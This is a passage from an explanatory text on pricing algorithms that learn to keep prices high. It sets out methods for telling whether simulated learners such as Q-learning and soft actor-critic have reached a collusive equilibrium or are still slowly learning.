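Frick compares these times with Stephanie Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations. Margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, and the increase took a couple of years. Prices there changed about once an hour, so two years is about 17,500 periods, much closer to the time soft actor-critic took than to the time Q-learning took. Firms rarely disclose what software they use, so the stations' algorithms may have worked quite differently from either.

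### How to tell an equilibrium from a slow transient

When several agents are learning, a flat price path is as poor a sign of convergence as it was for a single learner. A price can also stay constant forever without being an equilibrium, so it takes more than one test to tell what a run has reached.

One test is whether each agent is playing a best response to the other. Calvano and colleagues checked this by freezing one algorithm's final strategy, which gave the other a fixed environment, and solving the Bellman equations exactly. In about half the runs of the main experiment, both algorithms played best responses in the states that occurred in play. Algorithms that didn't play best responses lost little, and the average loss over all runs was 0.2%. Almost no pair played best responses in all 225 states.

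A version that takes less work checks only a single price cut. In the two-price game, a firm that undercuts a win-stay, lose-shift rival gains 0.030 at once. Both firms charge the low price in the next period, which costs the firm that cut its price 0.115, and then both return to the high price. The cut is therefore unprofitable. Against a rival that always charges the high price, the same cut gains 0.030 every time, with no later loss.

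Researchers need to calculate the profit from the cut as well as look at the price path. Den Boer and colleagues show that strategies that are not in equilibrium can produce the same fall and recovery in prices. An unprofitable cut does not prove collusion either. In Frick's simulations, price cuts were unprofitable in 41% of tests after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, compared with 36% at the end.

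Temporarily raising the step size can reveal unfinished learning, as it does for a single learner, and so can comparing runs with different step sizes. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, the share of extra profit stayed between 70% and 90% across a tenfold range of step sizes, which suggests that the high prices were not just an effect of one slow setting. A brief increase in exploration shows how fragile an outcome is. Under grim trigger, one accidental low price ends the high prices permanently, whereas under win-stay, lose-shift they return two periods later. The increase has to be small, because heavy exploration can remove the equilibrium itself.

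Restarting the algorithms with different initial estimates shows how much the outcome depends on where they start. When Asker and colleagues' algorithms maximized only current profit and updated their estimates for every price, all 100 runs ended at a price of 2.13. When they updated only the estimate for the price they charged, runs that differed only in their initial estimates ended at prices from 5.06 to 10. Calvano and colleagues tried several kinds of initial estimate, and the share of extra profit stayed above 70%.

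Runs that have finished learning can still end at different points, because a repeated pricing game can have many equilibria, so each end point needs its own best-response test. In one of Frick's runs, the final strategies had two resting points, one at the competitive price and one far above it. Prices returned to the higher point after a small price cut but fell to the lower one after a large cut. A restart close to the final prices would have missed the other resting point.

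Tests on frozen strategies also cannot show whether the agents would later forget what they have learned. Soft actor-critic trains on a store of past experience, and Frick reports that algorithms that had learned to punish price cuts tended to remember how until all the periods in that store were identical.
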